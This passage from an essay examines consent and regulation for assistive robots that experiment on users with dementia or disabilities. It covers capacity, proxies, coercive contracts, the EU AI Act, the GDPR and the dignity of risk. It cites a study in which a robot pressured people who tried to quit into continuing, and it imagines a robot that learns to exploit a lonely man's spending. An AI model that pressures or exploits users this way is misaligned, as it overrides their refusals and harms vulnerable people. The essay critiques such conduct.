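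Sedenberg and colleagues also favour letting people adjust their consent over time and allow some uses of their data but not others. Where knowing about a test would spoil it, they suggest asking for consent many months earlier, so that people agree and then forget, or, failing that, asking afterwards and destroying the data of anyone who refuses. Neither idea suits an assistive robot, because a woman with dementia may forget that she ever agreed, and destroying the data does not help a user whom the robot has already frightened by approaching her.

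Understanding the terms does not guarantee that a user can act on them. In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a robot supervised people doing menial tasks. The participants knew they could quit at any time, but when they tried to, the robot urged them to carry on, and almost half obeyed. Some said that arguing seemed pointless because they did not think the robot could respond to anything unexpected. These participants could have walked out, whereas a user who depends on the robot has more reason to give in. A robot that experiments on its user should therefore accept the first refusal and never try to change the user's mind.

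Berzuk and colleagues conclude that designers should bring people's impression of a robot into line with what it can do and preserve people's freedom to decide. In one of their examples, a robot turns its painted eyes away while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. They think some mismatch is unavoidable in a social robot, since a smile suggests a feeling that the machine doesn't have. This gives reason to doubt that any user's consent is perfectly informed. Still, the woman with the drink can decide whether the robot may vary its speed without a correct theory of its inner life, as long as she knows that it is testing her reaction, what it will record and how to make it stop.

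### Capacity that comes and goes

Dosso and colleagues treated consent as an ongoing process because their participants' capacity to decide might fluctuate. They used teach-back, in which people explain the study in their own words, and this would also work for a robot's experiments. Once a month, a carer could ask a resident what the robot is going to try and what she can do if she dislikes it. The robot should not run this check itself, since it would be judging whether its own experiments may continue.

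A resident who understands the answers at ten in the morning may not at six in the evening. Her morning consent should not cover evening experiments if by then she is too confused to object. The robot could still play songs it has already learned she likes. Playing only those songs would slow its learning about evenings, when a resident who becomes agitated late in the day may most need something calming. Caregivers might therefore have to try new songs themselves at that hour.

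There is little evidence on how well such a process works in severe dementia. Dosso and colleagues excluded people with advanced cognitive impairment, and the two participants with dementia could follow a video interview. The residents for whom the Ghent robot was designed might not be able to explain anything back. They can still turn away, push the robot or cry, and staff should treat any of these as a refusal, even if a relative has signed a form.

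When a relative decides for the user, the right decision can depend on the standard the relative must apply. Suppose a daughter wants the robot to try different ways of coaxing her mother to exercise, but her mother has always disliked being coached. The daughter can reasonably agree if she must choose what is best for her mother's health, but she should refuse if she must choose what her mother would want. Under the Common Rule, a legally authorized representative can consent to research for someone else, and state law determines who that is. Sedenberg and colleagues follow the commission behind the Belmont Report in adding that the person should still choose for herself as far as she is able.

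Relatives also have interests. A robot that keeps a mother quiet lets her children visit less often, and its records may reveal things to them that she would rather keep private. Sedenberg and colleagues ask whether all of a parent's children should see such data or only the one who cares for her, and leave the answer to designers and families. The children's privacy needs protection too. In another invented case, a robot overhears a dying man's children discussing how they will clear out his house, and mentions it to him the next day. The father could not have consented to that recording on his children's behalf.

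Someone with early dementia could write down which experiments she would accept later, much as people write instructions about future medical treatment. Such instructions are difficult to apply if she agreed to new music but now covers her ears when the robot plays it. It would be wrong for the robot to keep playing because she had agreed in writing, so her instructions should permit an experiment but never force her to sit through it.

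### When refusing means losing the robot

Berzuk and colleagues discuss contracts that a customer must accept whole or not at all. A parent who thinks that an autistic child needs a certain robot may sign whatever terms come with it, and courts seldom interfere with such terms. If the woman in the wheelchair can't have the robot without letting it experiment, her signature shows that she wants drinks, but not that she agrees to the experiments.

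A user who refuses to let a robot learn her preferences will inevitably get somewhat worse service. Suppose the robot delivers six drinks out of ten the way she likes with its factory settings, and would deliver nine after learning. If she refuses and keeps the factory settings, she gives up the three good deliveries in ten that learning would have added. If the company switches the robot off because she refused, she gets no drinks at all. The extra loss has nothing to do with learning and puts pressure on her to agree.

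A company should therefore sell a version that works without exploring, and let the user or a carer adjust it by hand. The company may object that this costs money and deprives it of data that would improve the robot for everyone. Those are reasons to offer customers something in return for allowing the robot to explore, but they don't justify withholding a drink from someone who refuses.

### What the law requires of a robot that learns

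No single law covers exploration by an assistive robot. The main ones, as of December 2026, are these:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Since February 2025 | An AI system must not exploit someone's age or disability to distort her behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Since August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI; anyone using emotion recognition must inform those exposed to it |
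| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | Risk management, records and human oversight |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Safe design, including for machines whose behaviour evolves |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 2018 | A specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, for using health data |
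| US Common Rule | Now | Review and consent, but only for research within its scope |
| UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | Now, in countries that have ratified it | Equal legal capacity, and support in exercising it |

The AI Act's ban covers a system that has a prohibited effect even if nobody intended it. A robot would probably violate the ban if it learned by trial and error that a lonely man buys whatever it recommends late at night, and used this to empty his savings. A robot that played a resident a song she disliked would not, because the harm is too small and the robot has exploited nothing. The ban therefore restricts how a robot uses what it learns more than how it learns it.

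The duties for high-risk systems are more demanding, but they may not apply to a program that learns preferences. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience serves no safety function. A program that learns which cup someone likes therefore avoids one route to high-risk status. According to the law firm Cooley's guide to the changes, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, such functions escape the duties only if their failure would not endanger health or safety. A program that learns how fast to move a fork towards someone's mouth could therefore still count as high-risk. The Act separately lists emotion recognition among high-risk uses, so a robot like the one from Ghent, which scored its actions by residents' facial expressions, would generally face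 the full duties from December 2027.

The AI Act also requires real-world tests of certain high-risk systems to have informed consent, protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and a right to withdraw without being disadvantaged. Users of an exploring robot need similar protections. But these rules apply to tests before a product goes on the market, so European law has much the same limit as American law.

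The Machinery Regulation deals more directly with exploration. Its safety requirements cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour", whose makers must assess in advance the hazards that could arise as that behaviour changes. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of interacting with it and, where relevant, have it communicate its planned actions to people in a way they can understand. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, the European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk machinery by August 2028. A designer could turn the Machinery Regulation's requirements almost directly into limits on what a robot may try, but none of these rules obliges a maker to ask the user's permission.

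Data protection law sometimes requires permission. A record that a woman leaned back when the robot came within half a metre is personal data, and if it reveals something about her impairment, it is also health data. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on her consent must make it as easy to withdraw as to give. Her consent may not count as freely given if she had to agree to unnecessary data use to get the service. The company must also state its purposes, so permission to learn her preferred distance does not automatically let it use the records to design another product. But data protection law governs the data, not how the robot approaches her, so a robot that kept no identifiable records could frighten her without breaking that law.

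Privacy was the only concern raised in all seventeen of Dosso and colleagues' interviews. One care partner wanted robots to handle information with the same respect as a medical record, and another wanted to be sure that a robot would not see people in the shower or on the toilet. Only 32% of the 47 policy documents in the study listed data collection as a concern, but the researchers gathered those documents in 2021, before the AI Act existed.

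If an experiment injures someone, new EU product liability rules will help them claim compensation. The rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and cover medically recognized psychological harm. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning.

The disability convention binds states, not manufacturers, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Article 12 recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. The UN committee that monitors the convention goes further and wants states to replace guardianship, which many countries still have, with supported decision-making. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the committee wants others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences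 rather than their own view of her interests. Article 15 prohibits medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without free consent. It is unsettled whether the trials a robot runs after it is sold count as scientific experimentation, and the answer depends on the same distinction between care and research.

### Protection and the freedom to take risks

A company should not find out what goes wrong with a robot by trying it on people who can't step back or speak up. *Respect for Persons*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains that the principle includes additional safeguards for people with diminished autonomy. Van de Poel would allow experiments on vulnerable people only if they receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology.

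Disability advocates have long objected to overprotection. Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, argued in 1972 that there is dignity in taking ordinary risks and that overprotection removes it. On this view, banning robots that experiment on their users for everyone with dementia would insult the people the ban was meant to protect. It would also leave them with robots suited to other people's preferences. A care partner in the Canadian interviews complained that people forget those with dementia "still have opinions".

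The dignity of risk applies to risks that a person chooses to take. When a robot selects a fast approach at random, its algorithm imposes the risk on the user. The principle therefore does not justify a company experimenting on a user without asking her. It does support asking her, even when others doubt her judgement, and accepting a yes that her family thinks unwise.

The two positions conflict when a user wants to take a risk that the people around her want to prevent. Suppose a woman with a weak grip wants the robot to hand her tea so that she can find out whether she can still hold a cup, but her daughter is afraid she will be scalded. It seems better to reduce the danger and leave the choice with the mother than to let the daughter refuse, as a purely protective rule would. The robot can offer the tea lukewarm, in a cup with a lid, and keep its gripper underneath. If the mother insists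 on hot tea and understands what could happen, she should be able to have it, as she could if she lived alone and had the use of her arms.

This freedom has limits. A user can't accept risks on behalf of a visitor. She also can't judge the chance that a motor controller will fail, so the maker should keep fixed limits on force and speed near people, whatever she prefers. The dignity of risk is a weak argument for experiments that mainly serve the company, because she loses no independence by declining them.

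Advocates also object when others write the rules without them. The most frequently discussed recommendation in the Canadian interviews was a code of ethics for robots, but one care partner asked "whose ethics get to inform that code?" Another suggested that policymakers include as many members of the public as experts in their discussions. Only two participants were living with dementia, so the study relied mostly on what other people thought people with dementia would want.

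### What a defensible procedure would contain

A workable procedure would put most of the effort on the maker, before the sale, and ask little of the user each day:

1. **Limits.** The maker lists what the robot may vary, how far, how often and what it records. It uses simulations and questions wherever these can replace trials on people.
2. **Review.** An independent committee that includes disabled people examines the list. It looks again when the maker changes the software or users report harm.
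3. **A start without experiments.** The robot arrives with exploration off. The user turns it on separately for speed, distance, music and so on, and loses no basic help if she never does.
4. **Explanation.** Someone who doesn't profit from the sale explains the choices, and the user describes them back in her own words.
5. **Announcement.** The robot says what it is about to try and stops at a refusal or a sign of distress. It doesn't ask for a reason or count her silence as approval.
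6. **Renewal.** Permission lapses after three months or when her health changes. At times of day when she can't object, the robot keeps to what it knows.
7. **Representatives.** A relative who decides for her follows her known wishes, and her own refusal overrides the relative's consent.
8. **Records.** She or someone she chooses can read a plain list of the robot's trials. The company needs separate permission to use the results for other customers.
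9. **Compensation.** The maker pays for injuries that the experiments cause, without requiring her to prove which line of software was at fault.

The robot that runs 1,100 trials a year would take up about two and a half hours of the user's time with a half-hour explanation, three ten-minute renewals of consent and a five-second announcement before each trial. Asking permission every time would take about six hours. The review would cost a small company more than it would cost a large one, but the committee examines each version of a product once rather than repeating the review for every home.

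The procedure works least well for a resident who can neither understand the choices nor reliably show that she objects. For her, the robot could follow a stricter rule and try a new action only if it predicts that the action will suit her at least as well as what it already does. A robot that explores so little might miss something that would calm her better. A caregiver who knows her could still sit beside her, play an unfamiliar song and watch her face.
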